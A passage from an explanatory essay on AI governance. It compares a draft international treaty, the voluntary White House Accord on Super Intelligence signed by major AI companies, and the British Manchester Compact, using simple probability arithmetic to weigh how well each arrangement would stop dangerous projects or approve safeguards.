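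The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. It predicts support from people who worry more about unemployment, war or misuse than about losing control of AI. Their support would make the coalition larger, but its members might later disagree about when the danger had passed.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a much weaker arrangement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

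Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to manage those controls, an outside auditor to check that they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the team. Company representatives will meet regularly to agree on standards. But the signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", so each company still decides whether its own system is safe enough.

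If six companies each independently misjudge a harmful project 20% of the time, at least one of them starts it 74% of the time. If each company also needed approval from its own auditor, who made independent mistakes at the same rate, the chance would fall to 22%. A good project that any of the six could build would still go ahead more than 99% of the time. An auditor who can report a problem but not stop a project gives less protection, and one whom the company chooses and pays may also be slower to find problems.

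According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord may help a company notice a danger it would otherwise have missed. It does much less to restrain a company that knows the risk and goes ahead for profit, or a competitor that never signed.

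### The Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to decide instead. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a Manchester Compact with four guardrails. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

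Governments would still have to turn these principles into a test that a particular AI system could fail. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of possible standards before the next meeting of the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, although members of Parliament want stronger oversight.

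Burnham says that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the future of AI. But the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, where voters do not choose national leaders in competitive elections. If China joined a compact, elected governments would not be the only ones deciding, but excluding China would leave out one of the two leading AI powers.

IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that all 20 members approved a statement in September on speeding up innovation and investment. In it, the G20 called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". A country that opposed strict AI rules in 2027 could cite that sentence.

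The five judges had to agree before a dangerous project could start, so one cautious judge could prevent it. Under the Compact, governments would instead have to agree before a safeguard could apply to everyone, so one permissive government could block it while companies continued. If 20 governments judged independently and each wrongly rejected a useful safeguard 5% of the time, all 20 would accept it only 36% of the time. Negotiators can improve those chances by weakening the text until nobody objects. Or the willing governments could bind their own companies to stricter rules, but they would still need a way to stop those companies from moving their most dangerous work to a country that refused.
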